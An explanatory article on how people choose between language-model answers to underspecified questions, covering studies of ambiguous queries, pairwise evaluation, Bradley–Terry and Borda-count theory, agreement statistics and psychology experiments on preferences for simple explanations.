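# How people judge competing answers from language models to underspecified questions

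## What makes a question underspecified, and how people are asked to choose between answers

A question is underspecified when it omits information needed to decide which answer is best. "Is coffee good for you?", for example, omits the asker's health. One language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that generates text in reply to a request) might mention antioxidants and alertness, while another might focus on caffeine and blood pressure. Both answers can be accurate, but a healthy student and a patient with hypertension would have good reason to prefer different ones.

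People judge many competing answers to underspecified questions, usually by comparing two side by side and picking the better one. Companies and researchers use these choices to rank models and train new ones. Evaluators, the people who make the choices, often know no more about the asker than the models did. Research relevant to how they choose comes from statistics, psychology and AI evaluation, but much of it deals with the easier case of questions with one correct answer.

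### What the question leaves out

The coffee example comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which uses "context" to mean whatever would settle how to answer the question: who is asking, what they intend, and what would make a response useful. Some context describes the user, such as their expertise, age group or location. The rest describes the reply they want, such as its angle, format or level of detail.

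They sampled 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test language models. Most of the queries (2,500) came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. They then devised a set of types and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every query with one or more of them.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
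| Incomplete | Essential information is missing | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | The wording has several meanings | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
| Subjective | The answer rests on opinion or values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Many different detailed answers would serve | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |

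The shares overlap. The question about the best team, for instance, is both incomplete and subjective. GPT-4o also labelled 27.46% of the queries closed-ended, meaning they call for one short answer. That figure and the open-ended share add up to more than 100%, so some queries must carry both labels, which is a reason not to rely on the decimal places. The open-ended group also includes many queries whose answers an evaluator could judge without knowing the asker, so a narrower count is probably more useful here. Malaviya and colleagues had three models label whether each query needed more context to be answered, and all three labelled 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it.

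Other counts differ widely, largely because studies use different definitions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) cites earlier work that found several plausible answers to more than half of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The annotators in that work listed every answer they could support from Wikipedia, which catches much more ambiguity than asking whether a word has two meanings.

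Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small language model to find underspecified questions in benchmarks where every question has a recorded answer. It marked 15.9% of the sampled questions as underspecified in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% in FRAMES, a test for systems that look up documents before answering. The model agreed with existing labels on 71% of a test set split about evenly between underspecified and fully specified questions, and on 77% of a smaller set that a linguist had checked. At that error rate, most of the TriviaQA questions it marked could be false positives.

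The question in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper doesn't specify a country, season or measure of wealth, and GPT-4o's answer to it was marked wrong. A second model then rewrote the question to fit the recorded answer, so that it asked about revenue in the English Premier League. In English football, the Championship is the division below the Premier League, so a model that took "Championship" to mean that division would be marked wrong. Rewriting questions this way raised GPT-4o's score on the underspecified part of Natural Questions from 37.0% to 57.3%. However, the rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so Huang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound.

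### Why two models give different answers

When a question leaves out a detail, a model usually assumes one and answers. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?" and got an answer about the United States. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes the general pattern as committing to one interpretation without mentioning the others, and proposes replies that give several answers, each with its interpretation stated.

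Su and Cardie measured how often models ask a clarifying question instead of answering. They gave ten models, released between 2023 and 2025, a sample of 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they answered directly more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates partly reflect a tendency to say yes. This makes the contrast somewhat weaker, but it doesn't affect the finding that models rarely ask for clarification.

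Models seem to assume some contexts more than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary answers would be to different kinds of user. The ratings were higher for Western cultural contexts, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human raters scored a small sample of the same answers, and their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the income result needs more evidence.

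Chance also makes answers vary. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the software normally picks each piece at random, favoring the more probable ones. The same model may open with "Yes" on one run and "It depends" on the next, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. But answers also differ without this randomness. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, turned off the random selection, and their twelve models' answers still reflected different readings of the least clear questions.

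### How people and models respond to poorly posed questions

Srikanth and colleagues took their material from a Reddit forum where people can ask anything. One user asked why the TI-84 calculator was still so huge when a phone could do much more. An answerer took "huge" to mean popular and explained why teachers insist on that model. The asker replied that they had meant bulky. The researchers annotated 500 such exchanges and call a question poorly posed if answerers still cannot find a dominant interpretation after thinking about what the asker wants.

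To measure this, they had two models list the possible interpretations of each question and a third mark which interpretations each comment addressed. They weighted comments by upvotes, converted each interpretation's total into a probability p, and computed the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one interpretation and highest when the weight is spread evenly over all of them.

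A single human answer covered 44% of the listed interpretations on average, and a single model answer covered 77%, even though the instructions limited models to five sentences. People picked one interpretation and let the asker correct them, which the researchers call question negotiation. Even when people agreed on an interpretation, models often gave different ones. For example, most people took "Why can't I get drunk?" as a question about how the person was drinking, while models brought up the legal drinking age and interactions with medicines. The 77% is probably a little too high, because GPT-4o helped write the list of interpretations and was also one of the twelve answering, and because the list contained only 78% of the interpretations that students wrote themselves for 30 questions.

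In this study, askers whose questions were poorly posed were more likely to reply that an answer had met their need, sometimes because it raised something they had not considered. For example, a person who asked about the resting position of the tongue was pleased to learn that it may relate to one's native language. This suggests that the best answer is not always the one that matches what the asker had in mind. The study does not show whether an evaluator would prefer a broad answer or a narrow one, because nobody in it chose between the two.

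Newer systems that search the web before writing a long report have the same problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what three junior researchers left out of their queries while using such an agent for two weeks. Of 176 queries that the junior researchers later had to make more specific, 45% lacked scope (a period, place or population), 37% a technical term and 33% a stated preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark queries and ran three agents on both versions.

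Without any of the three kinds of detail, scores against the original requirements fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. An agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. Agents that noticed the missing details and stated an assumption did no better than agents that noticed nothing, and in three of four conditions their scores fell further, perhaps because they noticed mainly the harder cases. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, found a similar reluctance in agents that carry out computer tasks, which requested clarification in roughly one run in ten under three of the four control programs tested.

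Wen and colleagues found no significant drop in how well the cited documents supported the reports' claims when queries were shortened. In one example, the full query asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the surgical detail, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. An evaluator who saw only the shortened query and checked the references would have found little to object to. The scores came from a model judge, a language model used in place of a person, and no human compared the reports.

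### The comparison itself

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator reads a question and two answers, usually without the models' names and in random order so that neither model gains from its position. The evaluator picks one answer or declares a tie, and sometimes gives a reason. Evaluators include paid raters, users of public sites, specialists when the subject requires them, and increasingly other models. On a site like Chatbot Arena, the evaluator is also the asker and so knows the context, but the recorded vote does not include it. A paid rater typically does not know the asker and has to imagine who would ask the question.

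Malaviya and colleagues ran a typical version. They recruited evaluators through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and gave them a practice task first. For each pair of answers, three evaluators each chose one answer or a tie and explained the choice in writing, and the majority decided the result. Their main experiment gave some evaluators the missing context, but the figures here come from those who worked without it. GPT-4o's win rate, the share of comparisons its answers won, was 40.24%, against 48.78% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the rest were ties. Those percentages work out to 33 wins for GPT-4o, 40 for Gemini and nine ties among the 82 pairs, out of 100, that produced a majority.

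Public leaderboards combine verdicts like these into a ranking, using methods that raise their own mathematical problems. A company choosing between two versions of an assistant can ask its testers or customers to make the same comparison. Developers also use the verdicts to train models to produce the sort of answer that evaluators chose, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training may contribute to the behaviour described above. Su and Cardie suspect that models don't express uncertainty because human raters reward answers that look helpful, though they did not test this.

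### Three kinds of error

An evaluator can pick a wrong answer. Most experiments on how people judge AI output measure this error because researchers can count it whenever a question has a known correct answer.

A misfit is harder to catch because the chosen answer is true and would suit somebody, just not the person who asked. For example, people might choose an answer that praises coffee's antioxidants when the asker has hypertension. To count misfits, a researcher must know who was asking or what they wanted. Wen and colleagues kept the complete query and scored against it. Without such a record, researchers can't tell whether a vote was a mistake, since that could depend on who was asking.

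The remaining error occurs when someone interprets the votes. If both answers are fine and the evaluator has no strong view, but the form requires a choice, the evaluator picks one, perhaps for its tidier layout, and the vote is recorded as a preference. In the comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the agreement rate, which is the average share of evaluators who gave the most common verdict, was 70.67%. That is not far above the 63% that three people would average if they chose at random among the first answer, the second and a tie. (Some studies instead report kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.) The 70.67% works out to 30 unanimous pairs, 52 that split two to one, and 18 on which the three evaluators gave three different verdicts. A seven-pair lead based on such votes is weak evidence that people prefer one model.

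Some disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in judgment rather than noise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a hand analysis of cases in two datasets where annotators had split. Often both answers addressed a valid reading of the request, and the annotators had favoured different readings. In other cases they differed over length, format or whether a refusal was acceptable. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts only lapses of attention and unclear instructions as noise, and treats disagreement that stems from people's beliefs and experience as information worth keeping. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic from random variation. A single vote per pair doesn't show whether the evaluator had a firm preference or almost none, so researchers need repeated judgments to tell the two kinds of variation apart, either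 from the same evaluator on another day or from many evaluators whose backgrounds are known.

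## Theory: what a choice measures when the context is missing

Developers who use votes to rank or train models often convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single level of quality that evaluators perceive imperfectly. This assumption is reasonable when all evaluators judge by the same standard. But when a question omits the context, evaluators may imagine different askers, and the scores then combine their opinions of the answers with their assumptions about the asker.

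### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every answer a score, s, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. To fit the model, a researcher finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two answers, the lead can be calculated directly. If A won 80% of the votes, its lead is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

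Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the curve assumes each evaluator perceives the quality of both answers with some random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the vote shares follow the logistic curve. Under this model, a 60–40 split means that the answers are close in quality and people had trouble telling them apart. The same split could also arise because 60% of evaluators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, but the model cannot represent that.

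The model also rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must have the highest score and should usually beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators among the ways real votes break the model's assumptions.

Cycles can arise even if every evaluator is consistent. Suppose a third of the evaluators imagine a beginner asking the question and rank three answers in the order A, B, C. Another third imagine a professional and rank them B, C, A. The rest imagine a parent asking for a child and rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so a reader of the scores would conclude that evaluators found the answers equally good, although none of them did.

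### The coffee votes

Even with only two answers, the Bradley–Terry model can give the higher score to the one that is less beneficial on average. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask "Is coffee good for you?" are healthy and get 1 more unit of benefit from answer A, which is about antioxidants, than from answer B, which is about blood pressure. The other 20% have a health condition and get 10 more units from B than from A. If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, A wins 80% of the votes and gets a Bradley–Terry lead of 1.39, although B's average benefit is 1.2 units higher.

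On average, though, B is better by 1.2 units per asker, since A's advantage is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. The votes show which answer the typical asker prefers, but the average also depends on how much each person gains or loses. The numbers are illustrative. With a minority of 20%, B is better on average whenever the minority gains more than four times as much from B as the majority gains from A.

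*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from high-income families and vote against answers that mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the students who need it.

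They call anything that affects the votes but is missing from the training data "hidden context". This term is broader than "context" as used so far, because it covers the evaluator's identity, the criterion in the instructions and even random lapses, as well as the asker's circumstances.

In their formal model, as in the coffee calculation, the better answer for a given context always wins. If Bradley–Terry noise is added, A still gets most of the votes. Healthy askers would pick A 73% of the time and the others would almost always pick B, giving A 58% overall. Raising the minority's stake from 10 units to 1,000 would lower A's share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because the minority already votes for B nearly every time.

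When paid raters vote, the result depends on who they imagine is asking. If every rater pictures the most common asker, A wins all the votes. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that an ideal annotator would average over everything the asker might have intended. Raters who did this with the coffee question would rate B 1.2 units higher than A, and with Bradley–Terry noise B would win 77% of the votes. A could therefore win 100%, 80%, 58% or 23% of the votes with no change in what any asker gains from either answer.

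One problem with averaging benefits is that it requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who rejects averaging can reasonably defend the majority's choice, but would still need to know that a minority was badly served.

### Two ways to misjudge an answer

Pitis and colleagues use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They think many votes on AI answers, perhaps most, are non-basic, because extra information could reverse them. For instance, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor.

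They then show that the error in an estimated difference in quality between two answers is at most the sum of two parts. One comes from misjudging how good the answers are in a given context, and the other from misjudging how likely each context is. They derived this for reward models, which are programs trained to predict people's choices, but the algebra also applies to a person who weighs up who might be asking.

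For example, one evaluator might know exactly how much each asker would gain but believe that only 5% have the health condition. She would put A ahead by 0.45 units (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10). Another might know that the true share is 20% but think that those askers would gain only 2 units from B. He would put A ahead by 0.4 units (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). Both would pick A, the worse answer on average. If they were told that the asker has the condition, she would correct her mistake, but he would still underestimate the harm from A. This is one reason to expect that expertise and context will not substitute for each other.

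### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes with hidden context ranks the answers by Borda count. The Borda count comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Here, an answer's count is its average probability of beating each of the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a score for each answer that can take any value.

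Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its rivals, must equal the actual average. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. The predicted average rises with the score, so the answer with the higher actual average must have the higher score. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation before Bradley and Terry did.

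Suppose a third coffee answer, C, covers both the benefits and the risks. Suppose also that 60% of evaluators picture a healthy asker and rank the answers A, C, B, while 40% picture an asker with hypertension and rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (benefits) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B (risks) | 40% | – | 0% | 0.20 |
| C (both) | 40% | 100% | – | 0.70 |

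A beats each rival in a direct vote, but C gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. That seems sensible for a chatbot that cannot find out who is asking. The usual criticism of Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The ranking also depends on which answers are compared. Without B, which no evaluator ranks first, A would finish ahead of C. Adding three paraphrases of A to the original set would also put A in front, by 0.54 to 0.52, if evaluators split evenly between the wordings. Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer, so this could matter in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

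Borda count can reward insincere votes too. If A's supporters claimed to prefer B to C, they would cut C's count from 0.70 to 0.40 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a risk for systems trained on votes, since evaluators who care about the outcome have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### What extra votes cannot recover

Suppose the coffee drinkers with a health condition gained only 1 unit from B, the same as healthy askers gain from A. The votes would still split 80–20, but A would now be better on average, by 0.6 units. We cannot distinguish this case from the original one by the votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the gap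 between the Borda ranking and the ranking by average benefit can be large.

These results show what can happen but don't establish how often it does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores will generally put the answers in the right order if context changes the value of each answer by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution. Evaluators who differ only in mood might come close to meeting this condition. The coffee question doesn't, because context there produces many small gains for A and a few large losses.

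Someone who slightly prefers answer A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many votes by one person on the same pair of answers would therefore reveal how strong that person's preference is. But in a typical dataset each vote may come from a different person, so the overall share of votes for A mixes the strength of people's preferences with the number of people who prefer each answer.

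Halpern and colleagues bound the resulting loss, measured as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the chosen answer. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. No rule can avoid this growth when each person makes one comparison.

Asking each person for more than one vote would help, because single votes can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter under fairly mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a related result that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers.

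*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes using the time each choice takes, based on a psychological model in which strong preferences produce faster decisions. I expect this to work less well for underspecified questions, where an evaluator may be slow because they are wondering who asked.

### Questions with more than one correct verdict

Sometimes an evaluator thinks that more than one verdict would be right. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) call a task indeterminate if some of its items have more than one correct response. They distinguish two causes: ambiguity, when the task gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, and vagueness, when it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. In "Is coffee good for you?", "you" is ambiguous because it could refer to different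 people, and "good" is vague because the question doesn't specify how much benefit would count.

In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, raters judge whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, taking "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War. The researchers put both responses in the item's valid response set, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation.

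Conventional scoring accepts only one response per item, usually the one that most raters gave. This makes a model look worse than it is. If 30% of items have two valid responses, a model that always gives a valid one might match the recorded answer on only half of those items and score 85% instead of 100%. Guerdan and colleagues found the same downward bias in a simulation, and it grew with the proportion of indeterminate items. Researchers who can estimate that proportion can at least calculate a range for the true score.

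The 2024 framework applies only to tasks with a fixed list of responses, not to open-ended answers. It therefore cannot be used to determine which of two essays on coffee is correct, but it can be used to describe a person's verdict when comparing them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a follow-up by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), covers how to check a model judge when items have no single right label. The usual method is to make human raters choose one verdict and then measure how often the model judge matches them.

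Guerdan and colleagues show that forcing a choice loses information. Suppose 60% of evaluators think only A is acceptable and 40% think only B is. The votes split 60–40. They would split the same way if 20% accepted only A and the other 80% accepted both and chose at random. The 2025 paper proves that researchers can recover the underlying opinions from forced choices only if the form has a separate option for every combination of verdicts that an evaluator might find reasonable. On a yes/no form, they could add "maybe" and tell evaluators to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

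A tie option only partly solves the problem for pairwise comparisons. When the choices are A, B and tie, there are seven possible combinations of reasonable verdicts. One is "A or B, depending on who is asking". An evaluator who holds this view about coffee can't record it accurately, because a tie means that the answers are equally good.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the model judge that best matched raters' forced choices sometimes performed up to 31% worse than the judge their method selected. This happened because people and models often resolve the same indeterminate item differently when they have to pick one option. The tasks included rating toxicity, relevance and factuality, so the result supports the general argument more than it shows how much forced choices distort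 pairwise comparisons of answers.

### How to read an agreement rate

The agreement rate, the share of evaluators who give the most common verdict, can look high even if everyone votes at random. With three evaluators and two equally likely options, all three agree 25% of the time (0.5³ + 0.5³). Otherwise they split two to one, and the rate is 2/3. The expected agreement rate is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%.

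With a tie option, three evaluators can give three different verdicts. If evaluators choose A 45% of the time, B 45% and a tie 10%, the chance that all three agree is 0.45³ + 0.45³ + 0.1³ = 18.3%. The chance that all three differ is 6 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 12.2%, because the three verdicts can occur in six orders.

| Outcome | Share giving the most common verdict | Probability with two options (50/50) | Probability with ties (45/45/10) |
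|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1 | 25% | 18.3% |
| Two agree | 2/3 | 75% | 69.5% |
| All three differ | 1/3 | 0% | 12.2% |
| Expected agreement rate | | 75% | 69% |

The chance level also falls as the panel grows, so rates from panels of different sizes aren't comparable. Five evaluators choosing at random between two options would average 69%.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. It equals (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where observed agreement is usually the share of pairs of evaluators who agree. When three evaluators are unanimous, all three pairs agree, and when they split two to one, only one pair does. Random voting between two equally likely options is unanimous 25% of the time, so average agreement between pairs is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%. This equals the expected agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa is also 0 for random votes split 45/45/10 among three options, where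 observed and expected agreement are both 41.5%. With three evaluators and two evenly balanced options, if an average of 80% of evaluators vote with the majority, kappa is only 0.2.

When Malaviya and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the evaluators were unanimous on 30 of 100 pairs. Random votes split 45% for A, 45% for B and 10% for a tie would produce 18 unanimous pairs, so the agreement was not all due to chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.1 if the evaluators' verdicts had that overall split and about 0.2 if they were divided equally among the three options.

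Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of about 65% between annotators choosing between two answers. If this is the share of annotator pairs that agreed, and each option was chosen equally often, it implies a kappa of about 0.3. The figure cannot be the share of a three-person panel that sided with the majority, because with two options that share is always at least two-thirds.

Kappa can also be misleading. If one model is better and wins 90% of the votes, the agreement expected by chance between pairs of evaluators is 82%. Observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17, even though evaluators mostly gave the same verdict. It helps to report the distribution of verdicts alongside either number.

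Neither measure shows whether the evaluators chose well. Panels of three randomly chosen coffee drinkers would average 84% agreement, usually in favor of the answer that is worse on average. If all the evaluators assumed the asker was healthy, they would agree completely.

### When disagreement is noise and when it is information

Averaging more votes is the right response to disagreement caused by random error. But when evaluators disagree because they make different assumptions about the asker, more votes only give a more precise estimate of how common each assumption is among them.

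Researchers can distinguish guessing from firm disagreement by asking each evaluator to compare the same two answers twice. Suppose votes split 60–40. If everyone is guessing, with a 60% chance of choosing A, each person has a 52% chance of giving the same verdict twice (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone will repeat their verdict. Some people will remember their first vote, so the test works better after a delay or with similar pairs of answers.

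An evaluator's votes can be consistent without being informative about the asker, for example if the evaluator always picks the longer answer. To test whether evaluators disagreed because they made different assumptions about the asker, researchers can supply the missing context and see whether agreement rises. When Malaviya and colleagues did this, agreement often rose by a few points. Any remaining disagreement may reflect different values, different knowledge or carelessness.

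Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context in existing votes. Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the method was trained on the helpfulness votes, and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness votes. When the researchers pooled the votes and hid the criterion, the figure fell to 53%.

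So researchers can detect missing information from disagreement. But the method also counts random error as hidden context, so they can use a wide range of scores to choose which answers to examine, but must still work out why people disagreed.

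## Psychology experiments: why simple and familiar patterns attract people

Suppose someone asks two language models which number comes after 2, 4, 8. One answers 16, because each number is double the one before. The other answers 14, using the rule n² − n + 2, which gives 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3. Both rules fit the three numbers, and the question doesn't specify where the numbers came from.

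Most evaluators would probably pick 16, but that would be wrong if the asker was working out how many regions overlapping circles can make on a page. One circle makes two regions, its inside and its outside. Two circles can make at most four, three at most eight, and four at most 14.

People who favor 16 show a simplicity preference, the tendency to choose the explanation or pattern with fewer causes, parts or adjustable numbers. Psychologists have studied it mainly by asking people to explain the symptoms of imaginary diseases. The researchers set the probabilities, so they know when the simpler explanation is the wrong choice.

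### When the simpler rule is the better bet

*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* notes that infinitely many curves can pass through the same few points on a graph, but that a straight line seems more reasonable than a wavy one. Probability theory can justify this intuition without assuming that the world is simple.

Compare two hypotheses about the sequence. The first is that someone started at 2 and kept doubling, which predicts 2, 4, 8 with certainty. The second is that someone used one of 100 other rules, all equally likely, of which only one produces 2, 4, 8. If the two hypotheses seemed equally probable before we saw the numbers, Bayes' rule gives

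P(doubling | 2, 4, 8) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99%. The family of 100 rules does badly because it could have produced many other sequences, so it gets little credit for this one.

The calculation assumes that the person thought of doubling from 2 before seeing the numbers. If they thought of it afterward, they should also count similar rules they might have used, such as tripling or starting from 3. If doubling from 2 was one of 20 equally likely multiplication rules, the probability that the sequence came from multiplication falls to 5/6, or about 83%.

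Context can also reverse the result by changing the starting probabilities, even when the sequence stays the same. If the question came from a chapter on counting regions, we might begin with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the 100 rules. They would then end up ten times as probable as doubling.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, used made-up diseases to limit the influence of medical knowledge. In a typical scenario, an alien named Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Students at an elite university chose the most satisfying explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs of diseases.

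When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. That choice is sensible if all three diseases are equally rare, since having two rare diseases is less likely than having one. In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. She divided the students into eight groups of 18 and gave each group different numbers. In six groups, the numbers made the pair of diseases more likely than the single one.

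The table shows some of the results, including two from a later experiment that changed the wording or gave more information.

| What the students knew | Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about frequency | – | 96% |
| Frequency of each disease | 15:1 | 94% |
| Frequency of each disease | 9:10 | 89% |
| Frequency of each disease | 2:3 | 61% |
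| Frequency of each disease | 1:2 | 67% |
| Frequency of each disease | 1:10 | 39% |
| Frequency of each disease, with the question asking for the "most likely" explanation | 2:3 | 46% |
| Frequency of each disease and of each pair | 2:3 | 17% |

Overall, 71% of the 144 students chose the single disease, though the frequencies did affect their choices. Lombrozo's statistical analysis suggests that, as a group, they behaved as if they initially believed the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval: 2.3 to 6), then adjusted for the frequencies roughly as they should.

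A preference of that size could cause many wrong diagnoses. Suppose disease A causes both of a patient's symptoms and affects 1 person in 100. Disease B causes one of the symptoms and disease C causes the other. B and C each affect 1 person in 5, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. The chance of having both B and C is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, four times the chance of having A.

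Among 10,000 people, 100 would have A and 400 would have both B and C, including four who had all three. A doctor who diagnosed A in all 496 people with both symptoms would be right about only 100 of them. If people favored single causes by a factor of four, their preference would cancel out the evidence for B and C, and about half would choose A.

Much of the error seems to come from difficulty combining two frequencies. When Lombrozo told students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose the less likely single disease, compared with 61% of the earlier group, who had to work out those numbers themselves. Asking for the "most likely" explanation had a smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. With that wording, students who chose the single disease were more likely to fail a math problem about joint probability.

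Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, also gave participants the joint probabilities. Their 221 Japanese students rated diagnoses with one cause and diagnoses with two about equally. How well a diagnosis matched the observed symptoms affected the ratings much more. However, the students rated each diagnosis for a different patient, so they never chose between a simple and a complex explanation of the same case. In a second experiment, teaching people about the structure of explanations made the number of causes matter more, so this kind of teaching may not correct a preference for simple explanations.

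Choosing the simple explanation can also affect what people believe about the evidence. Lombrozo showed another 108 students the aliens' test results a few at a time, asked for an explanation, and then asked how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%. The gap was wider when the pair was ten times as likely (29% against 10%), but the estimates varied so much that this difference wasn't significant on its own. If evaluators of AI answers behave similarly, the reasons they write after voting may overstate the case for the answer they picked.

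### What people count as simple

An explanation with more causes can seem simpler if one of them explains the others. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo give the example of someone with insomnia and a poor appetite. The two problems may have arisen separately, or depression may have caused both. The second explanation adds a third cause, but only the depression is left unexplained.

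Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with alien diseases. In one version, Hummel's disease could cause two other diseases, which together produced the symptoms. Here, 83% of participants chose the explanation that included Hummel's disease over one in which the other two diseases arose independently. In another version, Hummel's disease could cause only one other disease, so including it left the number of unexplained causes unchanged. Only 44% of participants included it, which is consistent with no preference. People therefore seem to prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, which the researchers call root causes.

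Only 36 people passed the reading checks in that experiment, and some may have assumed that the two diseases rarely occur together by chance. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed 291 other people how often the diseases occurred together. Participants still favored the explanation with one root cause, as if they had given it a 69% chance, or odds of just over two to one, before seeing the frequencies. Lombrozo's 2007 estimates were about four to one for students who read the frequencies and about two to one for those who saw individual aliens' test results. About half the people recruited for each experiment failed the checks, so the results come from fairly careful readers.

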